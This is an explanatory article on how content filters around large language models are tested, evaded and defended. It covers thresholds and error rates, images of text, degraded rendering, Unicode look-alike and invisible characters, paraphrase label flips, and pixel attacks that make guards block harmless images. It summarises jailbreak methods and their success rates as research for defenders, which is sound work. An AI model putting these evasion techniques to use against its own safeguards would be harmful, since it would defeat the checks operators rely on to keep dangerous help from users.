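# How content filters on large language models are evaded and defended

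## What content filters do and how they are tested

A content filter is a system, outside or alongside a large language model, that blocks or allows requests and answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large amounts of text and write replies to what users type. A model that can explain how vaccines work may also be able to help someone grow a pathogen, so the companies that run capable models use filters to block requests for that sort of help and answers that contain it.

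Filters make mistakes, and some people deliberately look for them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output that its safeguards should block. Companies and outside researchers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, in which people or programs test a system by trying to defeat it. The results depend heavily on what the testers counted as a success and which safeguards they had switched on.

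### The layers around a model

Filters are one safeguard among several. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers now combine safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring, so that the failure of any one does limited damage. This is usually called defence in depth.

The innermost layer is the model itself. After a model has learned from general text, its developer gives it refusal training, which teaches it to recognise harmful requests and decline them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers would have to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve.

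An input filter reads the user's request before the model does, and an output filter reads the model's answer before the user does. Either may be a guard model, a language model trained to filter content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the filters on Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, as "smaller automated AI systems" that run during the exchange. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that each filter needs a separate run of the guard model. The operator pays for that run on every message, even harmless ones. Some newer systems use an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together.

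A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text, instead of the text itself. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation. OpenAI uses detectors of this general kind, which it calls activation classifiers, to check every token (word or piece of a word) that a model produces and to pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive investigators. Anthropic's researchers also use a probe as a first stage, and the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

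Monitoring comes last, when the company searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. It cannot take back an answer that a user has already read, but it can affect how the model responds to later requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's refusals become stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

The failure rates of these layers can't simply be multiplied, because the evidence is against the layers failing independently. If they did, a model that wrongly answered one harmful request in ten and a filter that missed one in ten would together let through only one in a hundred. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared five monitors, including guard models and a probe, and all five caught requests that the model refused more often than requests that it answered. On one group of test requests, the ratio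 between these two catch rates ranged from 1.1 to 3.2. Most of what a monitor at the upper end of that range catches is requests that the model would refuse anyway.

### The pipeline as a formula

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the usual arrangement of a model between two filters as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt, the text that the user sends, and LLM is the language model. The formula runs from the inside out. The inner filter reads P and either hands it on unchanged or replaces it with a block or a stock reply. The model answers what it receives. The outer filter then does to the answer what the inner one did to the prompt.

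An attacker who wants some harmful result, G, has to meet three conditions at once:

- The input filter classes P as harmless.
- The output filter classes the model's answer as harmless.
- A judge, either a person or another model, finds that the text that finally reaches the user serves G.

The third condition is easy to overlook because a reply can pass both filters and still be useless to the attacker. A polite refusal is one example, and another is the confused reply of a model that could not follow a heavily disguised request. A change that hides the meaning from the filter may also hide it from the model or spoil the answer. In Xin and colleagues' comparison, some of the attacks that got past the filters produced weaker results. If the output filter would recognise the answer in plain form, the attacker has to disguise the answer too. Where the operator has added a probe, evading it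 is a fourth condition.

### What the tests count

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that a filter flags, and testers can measure it separately for the input filter and the output filter. The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that a filter wrongly blocks. A filter that blocked everything would have a perfect detection rate, so the detection rate means little without the false positive rate. To measure both fairly, Xin and colleagues paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt on the same topic. A filter that flags any mention of a topic does badly on these pairs because it also flags the harmless prompts.

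Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Many were measured on a model alone, without the filters that surround the models a large company's customers use. Studies also define success differently. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, could not reproduce some published rates, and they attribute part of the difference to definitions. Some studies count an attack as successful if the model does not openly refuse, while others require a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. The benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, scores each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and from 0 to 2 on whether it materially helps someone carry it out. In most categories of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation, so an answer that treats the act as acceptable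 can count even if it gives no useful help.

Models also give some harmful answers when nobody is attacking them. Across the eight models in the MLCommons test, 11.08% of answers to plain harmful requests were violations, compared with 18.65% under attack. The attacks added about 7.6 percentage points, so the second figure alone overstates their effect.

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so Maple and colleagues used a group of language models as the judge and checked its verdicts against human labels. The judge passed 16.4% of the harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. Its designers had preferred wrongly flagging safe answers to missing harmful ones. But the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark itself than on the human-labelled sample. At the sample's rate, it would have reported at least 37.9% of all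 the benchmark's answers as violations, about twice the figure it did report. The published rates do not show how much smaller the share was. Small differences between two attack success rates deserve little weight when the judge's verdicts are this uncertain.

### Moving the threshold

Many filters produce a score, say from 0 for certainly harmless to 1 for certainly harmful, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the filter blocks. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones in a day, and its operator considers three thresholds for its filter.

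| Block above (invented) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 850 | 150 | 10,000 | 85% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 970 | 30 | 50,000 | 97% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 250 more harmful requests but blocks 9,000 more harmless ones, or 36 for each additional harmful request stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 blocks 333 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Because harmful requests are so rare in this example, about twelve of every thirteen blocked requests are harmless even at a threshold of 0.5, where the false positive rate is just 1%.

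Which setting is best depends on how bad a miss is. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, uses a simple cost formula:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful content that gets through, and λ is the number of false alarms the operator would accept to avoid one miss. Multiplying R by the day's total traffic gives the number of harmless requests blocked plus λ times the number of harmful ones missed. If λ is 10, this total is 5,000 for the highest threshold in the table, 11,500 for the middle one and 50,300 for the lowest, so the highest is best. If λ is 100, the totals are 41,000, 25,000 and 53,000, and the middle threshold is best. If λ is 1,000, they are 401,000, 160,000 and 80,000, and the operator should choose the lowest threshold even though it blocks 50,000 harmless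 requests. The best filter can change in the same way. In the *Safety-Flag* tests, one model did best when harmful content was rare, and another did best only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily.

Anthropic set Claude Fable 5's filters cautiously, with a safety margin, which is a band of probably harmless requests that a filter blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. At launch, the margin in biology was so wide that the filter blocked almost every question, and the system sent those questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier later cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can reduce both wrongly blocked requests and missed harmful ones, because it can make the filter better at distinguishing the two. Anthropic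 checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't give miss rates for the old and new versions, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better accuracy and how much from a more permissive filter.

A threshold set for one population of users also transfers poorly to another. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* calibrated each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At the same settings, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless messages from a second collection. Some guards can barely be tuned. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at or very near 0 or 1. When held to a false positive rate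 of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harm.

### Why a filter and a model can disagree

Evasion works mostly because the filter and the model interpret the same message differently. If the filter interpreted every message exactly as the model does, an attacker could not hide a request from the filter and still get it across to the model.

A filter is usually smaller than the model it protects. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) argues that a filter must use less computation than the main model, since otherwise the operator could use the filter as the main model. It also argues that the model will therefore be able to process some messages that the filter cannot. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) shows that a filter may also inspect a shorter stretch of text than the model takes in.

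A filter may also have been trained on data unlike the text it checks. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that check the steps of an AI agent, a model that carries out actions for its user. Developers train and test such guards mainly in English. The experimenters translated the user's request but left the agent's proposed action unchanged, so the correct verdict stayed the same, yet the guards' verdicts often changed. With one Turkish instruction, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of steps to blocking 92%. This is an extreme case of a label flip, a change in a filter's verdict when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Here the guard wrongly blocked legitimate users, and a test in English would not have revealed the error.

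A larger filter narrows the gap between what the filter and the model can interpret, but it takes more compute to run. A linear probe also narrows the gap, because it uses the model's internal activations to classify the message. But the probe also learns from examples, and it can fail on messages unlike any of them.

An attacker can exploit the gap in four ways. The first is to change the form of a message, keeping its words but writing or presenting them differently, for instance as a picture of text. The second is to change the wording, so that a paraphrase or a poem carries the same meaning. The third is to change the context, leaving the request recognisable but placing it in a setting that makes it look legitimate, or splitting it into parts that each look innocent. The fourth is data poisoning, which means placing chosen examples in the training data so that the trained system misbehaves.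 This creates the misreading before anyone sends a request.

### Precedents in e-mail spam

Twenty years ago, e-mail spammers began putting their text into attached images, which word-based filters could not read. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) found images in 4% of the spam that reached their own mailboxes in late 2004 and the first eight months of 2005, and in 25% between April and August 2006. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (2007) reports that image spam rose from 10% to 35% of all spam over 2006. Fumera, Pillai and Roli treated the image as a different "coding" of the same message, extracting the words with text-recognition software and giving them to an ordinary text classifier. They expected spammers to respond by distorting the images. A year later, *Image spam filtering using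 textual and visual information* (Fumera, Roli and Biggio, 2007) addressed images that spammers had altered to defeat text recognition while keeping them readable to people.

Other attacks exploited the words that a filter associates with legitimate mail. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, added such words to spam, and 150 or fewer got half of the blocked messages past either of two common types of filter. When they could first send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough. The only effective remedy they found was to retrain the filter often on fresh mail. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked the retraining process. They sent spam full of ordinary words so that the filter would associate those words with spam. By controlling 1% of the training messages, they made it misclassify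 36% of legitimate mail. As a defence, they measured how much each new message reduced the filter's accuracy and excluded the most harmful ones from the training set. In a small trial this caught every one of the broad attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against messages aimed at a single future e-mail, because those did not reduce accuracy on the mail that the filter already had.

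## Words turned into images or altered characters

A vision-language model can read the words in a picture, such as a screenshot or a photographed page. A filter that checks only typed text misses those words, so users can evade it by putting text into images, as e-mail spammers did. Replacing characters in a typed message with unusual ones can have a similar effect, because the filter may no longer recognise a word that the model still recognises.

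### How a model reads text in a picture

Typed text reaches a language model as tokens. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source models in which a component called a vision encoder converts a picture into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers describing what the picture contains. The language model processes these together with the typed tokens. If the picture shows a sentence, the visual tokens carry enough information about the letters for the model to respond without having to write the sentence out, so a text filter has nothing to check.

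Models can also respond differently to the same words depending on whether they are typed or shown in an image. Sun and colleagues gave seven models ordinary test questions in both forms. With images, the models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter and often skipped the steps of a calculation. On a set of school mathematics problems, InternVL3-8B scored 42.5% from images. When the researchers had it transcribe each image first and then gave it the transcript as typed text, it scored 87.9%. The model could evidently read the words in the images but made worse use of them than of typed text. These tests did not concern safety, but they give a reason to ask whether refusal training also works less well on images of text.

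Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models for neurons, the single units of a network, whose activity causes the model to refuse. They tested each neuron by fixing it at its average value for harmless requests and measuring whether refusals became less likely. They found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model for typed requests, about 0.01% of the total, but between zero and nine for harmful pictures. Disabling the text neurons cut refusals of plainly harmful typed requests by 43 percentage points on average, whereas disabling the picture neurons changed them by about one point.

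They also paired pictures with a neutral typed question. The models refused between 10% and 93% of the time when the picture showed a harmful scene, and between 61% and 100% when it showed harmful words. Pictures of text therefore reach the refusal mechanism for typed text, and do so more reliably than harmful scenes. The researchers intervened on the neurons, so this is causal evidence about where refusals come from. But they chose requests that models usually refuse in typed form, so the result is weaker evidence about requests that models are already inclined to answer. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to harm conveyed visually.

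### Typed text compared with rendered text

Rendered text is text turned into an image. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts from a public collection to four models, first as typed text and then as images in twelve text sizes, each with a neutral typed instruction. Another model judged whether each answer complied. The table gives attack success rates, and its image column shows the highest rate from any text size.

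| Model | Typed text | Image of text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

Typed prompts succeeded more often than images on the first three models, and about equally often on Qwen3-VL. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, which were all jailbreaks designed for typed input. Nearly a quarter used GCG, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply. Such strings probably depend on their exact tokens, which are lost when the text becomes an image. The success rate of these prompts against GPT-4o fell from 76.4% typed to 4.9% as images. There was also a gap on the ordinary jailbreak prompts, which made up 58% of the set. Their success rate against Claude fell from 42.8% to 21.0%.

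The three proprietary models ran with their providers' filters switched off, so the figures measure only what the models themselves refused. With a filter on typed text, attackers could do better with images, even though Claude complies with them less often. If such a filter blocked 90% of typed jailbreaks (an invented figure), regardless of how Claude would have answered them, the typed success rate would fall from 46.6% to about 4.7%. The image rate would stay at 21.6%, because the filter would see only the neutral instruction.

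In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that typed instructions succeeded more often on average than instructions rendered as images, at 50.70% against 40.59%. They combined 272 harmful aims with various framings and accompanying pictures and delivered every combination both ways, which made 16,320 test cases for each of 16 models. Misreading explains little of the gap, since the rates were 50.89% and 42.34% when the researchers left out cases that the model had misunderstood. The gap ranged from 0.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 50.5 for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, but the published breakdown by model doesn't give its direction, so rendered instructions may have succeeded more often on some models.

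In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) found that images worked better than typed requests. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models. A bare typed request rarely succeeded on most of the models, with or without an unrelated harmless picture, while images built with four published attack methods succeeded much more often. Balakrishnan and colleagues probably got the opposite result because they put a jailbreak around the typed request.

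Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which property of an image makes an attack succeed. Published attacks change several properties at once, so the researchers tried to change one at a time while keeping the harmful instruction identical. But in two of their experiments, adding more pictures to a composite image also changed how visible the harmful text was, and they withdrew the conclusion that visual complexity matters. They could tie only one difference in success rate to a single measured property. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing pictures related to the request with pictures made for other requests lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points. The other models showed no detectable effect or gave results that were hard to interpret. Even the 12-point effect is weak support for a general cause, since different automated judges disagreed by roughly 10 points.

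Wang and colleagues found some further evidence that the content of an accompanying picture matters. A picture of an authorisation document raised the success rate by 13 points over no picture, while blank images, visual noise and nature scenes raised it by at most 2.2 points.

### Embedding distance

An embedding model converts a text or a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that items with similar meanings get similar lists. Balakrishnan and colleagues used two such models to measure how far each rendered prompt lay from its typed original:

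d = ‖ I/‖I‖ − T/‖T‖ ‖

I is the embedding of the image and T is the embedding of the typed text. Dividing each by its length leaves only its direction, so d is 0 when the two point the same way and grows as they diverge. Across the twelve text sizes, attack success rates tended to be higher when d was smaller, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

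Each of these correlations is based on only twelve averages, one per text size, and legibility alone could produce them. Text too small to read is far from its typed original and also gives the model no instruction to follow. Distance also did not predict which kinds of jailbreak would work. The group of prompts with the smallest average distance never succeeded as images on GPT-4o, while a group that was farther away succeeded 38.4% of the time. A filter that blocked the images closest to their typed originals would have let the second group through before the first.

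A follow-up by Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, tested whether the relationship is causal by altering hard-to-read images to reduce the distance. Attack success rates rose in many cases, but often because the model could now read the text. In one condition, GPT-4o failed to read 35 of 50 images before the change and 10 afterwards. Its refusals rose from 10 to 28, and only one attack succeeded. In other conditions refusals fell, which suggests that the alteration can also affect the decision to refuse. The evidence for this is limited because the researchers chose 50 prompts whose unaltered images had failed against both GPT-4o and Claude, so the success rates for those two models started at zero and could only rise. Mistral's rate, which started high, fell in three of the five conditions.

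### Text that is hard to read

*Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (Song, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 770 harmful requests, each placed in a role-play jailbreak and rendered at nine levels of image quality. At the lowest quality, the models could read nothing and the attacks failed. Success peaked at an intermediate quality, where the models could still transcribe most of the text, and was lower when the image was clear. The table compares typed text with the image quality at which each model did worst.

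| Model | Typed text | Degraded image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (reasoning) | 31.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (reasoning) | 36.7% | 86.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 66.7% |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 95.0% |

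Attacks succeeded more often with images than with typed text on every model. Taking the highest of nine results favours the images somewhat, but most of the gaps are too large for that to explain. The jailbreak wording also matters a great deal. Without the role-play, degraded images succeeded only 9.2% of the time on Doubao and 11.7% on a Qwen3-VL model, compared with 0% for typed text on both.

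These results are hard to reconcile with those of Balakrishnan and colleagues, who found that heavy degradation cut success rates by 34% to 96%. Their heavy degradation may have gone past the level where success peaks and made the images illegible. But moderate blur didn't raise their success rates, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more vulnerable to typed text than to images in their test, the reverse of the other group's result. The two groups used different prompts and judges, and nobody has yet run both sets of prompts through the same procedure.

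A model processes its input through a sequence of layers. Song and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer to separate 120 harmful texts from 120 harmless ones by that layer's activations, then applied the probes, unchanged, to images. The probes detected harm in the early layers when the images were clear. For degraded images, the early layers' activations resembled those for harmless text, and the probes detected harm only in the deeper layers.

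The researchers propose that deciphering poor text takes up capacity the model would otherwise use to recognise harm, so the request gets past safety mechanisms in the early layers. Poor images are also smaller and produce fewer visual tokens, but the researchers ruled this out as the explanation because padding the images to the size of the clear ones hardly changed the success rate. The probes show only that late detection and successful attacks occur together. Showing that the delay causes the failure would require moving the signal earlier, changing nothing else, and checking whether refusals return. A defender who probes only the early layers could miss degraded text that a deeper probe would catch.

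### Transcribing the image and filtering the transcript

The most direct defence extracts the words from the picture with optical character recognition (OCR) software or a vision-language model. The operator adds them to whatever the user typed and runs the combined text through an ordinary input filter. *DefenSee* (2025) adds a written description of the picture so that the checking model can consider objects and scenes as well as words. It also compares the request with stored malicious and harmless examples to reduce wrongful blocking.

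Song and colleagues tried a simpler version, instructing the main model itself to transcribe the image, assess whether the transcript was harmful and only then respond. On a Qwen3-VL model, the success rate of attacks using degraded images fell from 67.4% to 4%. The model refused none of 300 harmless document questions, and its answers became more accurate. However, the average output doubled in length, which takes more time and computation. The instructions also told the model to look for harm, so the experiment can't separate the effect of transcribing from that of the safety reminder.

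This kind of defence can fail when the transcriber reads less of the image than the model does. On the degraded images that Song and colleagues used, an outside OCR program got 67.7% of the characters right, while the ten models scored between 77.7% and 98.1%. A filter working from the OCR program's transcript would miss words that the model could act on. Average accuracy isn't a good guide to the danger, because one lost word can change a request. Sun and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a model's transcription errors and how well it answered from the image.

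The transcriber and the model may also read different text in the same picture. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images that each contained two overlaid phrases, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. People could read both phrases in 96% of the larger images. Six recent models read the outlined phrase in most of them but almost never the shaded one. When the researchers shrank the images, the outlines vanished and the models read the shaded phrase instead, with at least 93.7% accuracy. The phrases were harmless and the researchers did not test any filter, but if a filter and a model resize an image differently, the filter may approve one text while the model answers another. Giving the transcriber exactly the pixels that the model will receive removes that mismatch, though two different vision encoders could still read them differently.

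A model can read disguised text correctly and still misjudge it. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models as moderators of images posted on social media. They collected 1,700 images containing harmful text that was disguised but legible to people, and told each model to transcribe the text before giving a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 84.5% of the images as safe, and GPT-5 passed 98.6%. In many cases the models had failed to read the text. That might not matter for a chatbot, since a model can't follow a request it can't read, but people on a social network would still see the harmful text. In one group of images, the text was easier to read but appeared in an innocent-looking setting. Gemini transcribed the harmful text in 64.2% of these images but passed 83.7% of the group as safe, so it must have both read and approved at least 47.9% of them.

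A transcript also passes the attacker's words to the filter, and if the filter is a language model, those words may include instructions to it. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a small test of this weakness in a defence that captions an image and then checks the caption. Of 50 attempts of one type, 12 counted as successes, although most of these answers contained nothing that would work in practice.

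### Guard models that read images

A guard model with its own vision encoder doesn't need a transcript of the text in an image. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes several such models, including Meta's Llama Guard 4, which classifies typed text and mixtures of text and images. These models can judge the image and the typed request together, which matters when neither is harmful alone.

Guards' performance varies widely with the kind of image. *SingGuard* (2026) compares guards on images without accompanying text, using the F1 score. This combines the share of harmful images a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.83 on pornography, but 0.19 on violence and 0.0025 on weapons. On hateful memes, whose meaning depends on both the picture and the words in it, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.87 for the best guard. A guard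 that reads text in images fairly well may still be poor at recognising harmful scenes.

High detection rates can also be misleading. *Omni-UBench* (2026) replaced the harmful part of each input with meaningless content and ran the guards again. A sound guard should then have stopped flagging the inputs. One small model used as a guard, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, still flagged 87% of them on average, and a dedicated guard called MultiGuard flagged 77%. These guards were catching harmful inputs partly because they flagged almost anything that resembled a test case. Stronger models had a milder form of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 37% of one set of harmless inputs worded like known jailbreaks.

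### Making harmless images look unsafe

In August 2026, Shi, Yin and colleagues showed in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that an attacker can deliberately cause false alarms. They made small changes to the pixels in photographs of everyday scenes so that a guard model would treat the pictures as unsafe. They tested four guards with 100 photographs from each of two public collections. To imitate real use, they paired each altered picture with requests the attacker would not have known in advance, such as asking for an edit or a description.

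Before the changes, the guards flagged fewer than 0.5% of the harmless inputs. At the larger of the two permitted amounts of change, they flagged between 75.6% and 85.9%. The researchers could also target a specific label. When they chose violent crime, Llama Guard 3 Vision applied that label to 80.6% of the harmless inputs.

Wrongful blocking is an attack because it denies people a service they are entitled to use. The attacker doesn't have to contact the service, and can instead post the altered pictures where other people will find them and upload them in ordinary requests. The service then refuses those requests and may record violations against innocent users' accounts. If this happens often, users may stop trusting the filter, and the operator will be under pressure to raise the blocking threshold, which lets more harmful requests through. Poisoned training data can also cause wrongful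 blocking.

The attack requires full access to the guard's internal numbers, which is realistic for guards that anyone can download but not for a company's private filter. Pictures made for one guard worked on the others between 0.7% and 3.7% of the time, probably because the guards use different vision encoders. A service would be much harder to disrupt this way if it ran a private guard or blocked an image only when two dissimilar guards both flagged it, although the second option would also let through harmful images that only one guard catches.

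Simple image cleaning helps less. For one guard, compressing the picture reduced the rate of false alarms from 78.4% to 71.2%, and the best of three methods, smoothing the pixels, reduced it to 61.4%. The researchers describe the alterations as imperceptible, based on sample pictures and a computed measure of visual difference. That measure was noticeably higher for the larger alterations, so an attentive viewer might spot some of the altered pictures.

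### Safety training on rendered text

A third defence is to train the model to refuse harmful requests rendered as images, just as it refuses the typed versions. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Sun and colleagues trained models on images of questions, paired with the reasoning the same models had produced for the typed versions. Accuracy on images rose to match or exceed accuracy on typed text, and the models also improved on tests outside the training set. Refusals might transfer in the same way, but the experiment measured only whether answers were correct.

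Such training would need a wide range of images. The same researchers found that changing the font alone could shift accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, so a model trained to refuse clean, printed requests might still answer handwritten or blurred ones. *Making MLLMs Blind* trained a moderator on examples of disguised text, which improved it but did not remove the weakness. Training on rendered text would also do little about harmful scenes, because the neurons that Li and colleagues found respond mainly to words. They suggest applying safety training directly to the model's internal representation of pictures, and collecting more varied images for that training.

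### Altered and invisible characters

Altered characters can also hide a word in typed text. Unicode, a standard that covers nearly all the world's writing systems, assigns each character a number. Characters that look alike can have different numbers, and some characters are invisible. A filter that learned a word as one sequence of numbers may not recognise it when the sequence changes, while a larger model with more varied training can often still work it out. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) evaded six guardrails, including products from Microsoft and Meta, by altering characters or making computed changes to the text, with success rates of up to 100%.

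The usual defence is Unicode normalisation, which converts different ways of storing a character into one standard form before the text reaches the filter. The mildest version merges only exact equivalents, such as é stored as a single character and é stored as an e followed by an accent, so the text looks the same to readers. A stronger version also converts variants of a character, such as the wide Latin letters used in Japanese typesetting, into the ordinary form, but it also turns 10² into 102. Neither version merges the Cyrillic а with the Latin a, since they are different letters, or removes the invisible characters that separate or join letters, so operators have to add further rules to catch these.

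The further rules damage text in some languages. Persian spelling uses an invisible character to separate the parts of certain words, and Sinhala uses another to form combined letters, including one in the name Sri Lanka. Deleting these characters leaves misspelt words. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes garbles ordinary Russian, and stripping accents makes Vietnamese words that differ only in tone identical. An operator can avoid some of this damage by cleaning only the filter's copy of the message and sending the original to the model. But the filter then classifies damaged text in languages where it may already be less accurate, and its input again differs from the model's. A narrower rule flags only words that mix letters from two scripts, which ordinary Russian words rarely do. This leaves most legitimate text alone but misses words written entirely in look-alikes from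 one other script.

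## Paraphrase, metaphor and verse

A user can also try to evade a filter by paraphrasing a request or writing it as a poem. The result is ordinary text, so transcribing images and normalising Unicode don't help the filter detect it. A filter classifies such messages reliably only if its verdict depends on their meaning. Researchers test this by rewording messages without changing their meaning and counting how often the filter's label changes.

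### Counting label flips

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran such a test on six open guard models, two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Each guard scores a text from 0 to 1. In this study a high score means safe, and anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. One guard scored a polite refusal at 0.98 but scored another refusal, which mentioned unsafe conversations, at 0.41, classing it as unsafe.

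The researchers reworded models' answers, not users' requests, so their results apply most directly to output filters. An attacker has less control over the wording of an answer than over the wording of a request, but can ask for a particular style.

A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from a hate-speech collection called ToxiGen and wrote several paraphrases of each answer. The same model then judged whether each paraphrase meant the same as the original, and the researchers discarded those it rejected. This check was weak. The researchers tested the judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and only 64% of the pairs it accepted had been rated nearly equivalent. Counting only its most confident acceptances raised the figure to 92%, but then it missed more than nine in ten true paraphrases. Some flips may therefore be correct responses to a change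 in meaning. In one published pair, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which is a different instruction.

The label flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite verdict:

label flip rate = answers with at least one flipped paraphrase / all answers

The scores in this example are invented.

| Answer | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Flip? |
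|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 | No |
| B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.79 | Yes |
| C | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.31 | No |
| D | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.70 | Yes |

Two of the four answers had at least one paraphrase that changed the verdict, so the flip rate is 50%, even though only 3 of the 12 paraphrases changed it. The rate also rises with the number of paraphrases per answer. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, three per answer would give a flip rate of 14%, and twenty would give 64%. Repeated attempts help an attacker for the same reason, since only one has to succeed.

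In the real test, when a guard rated the original answer safe, it rated at least one paraphrase unsafe in only 0.5% to 4.3% of cases, depending on the guard. When it rated the original unsafe, it rated at least one paraphrase safe in 59% to 80% of cases. An attacker wants flips from unsafe to safe, but "unsafe" is only the guard's own verdict, and some of those answers were probably harmless. The groups of unsafe answers may also have been small, since percentages such as 59.38 and 79.49 match 19 of 32 and 31 of 39, though larger groups could also produce them.

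### Training a guard on its own scores

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give paraphrases of the same answer similar scores. Their method is self-supervised, meaning that the guard learns from its own scores and nobody has to label the answers.

1. The guard scores every paraphrase in a set.
2. A program converts each score p to log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 1.
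3. The program checks whether the scores have a long tail on one side. It uses the quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3, which are the values a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the sorted list: skew = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1).
4. It chooses a single target score, p̂, for the whole set. If the tail is on the safe side, the target is the 25th percentile. If the tail is on the unsafe side, it is the 75th. For a roughly symmetrical set it is the 40th, slightly towards unsafe.
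5. Training adjusts a small number of added parameters to reduce the average distance between the n scores and the target: L = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

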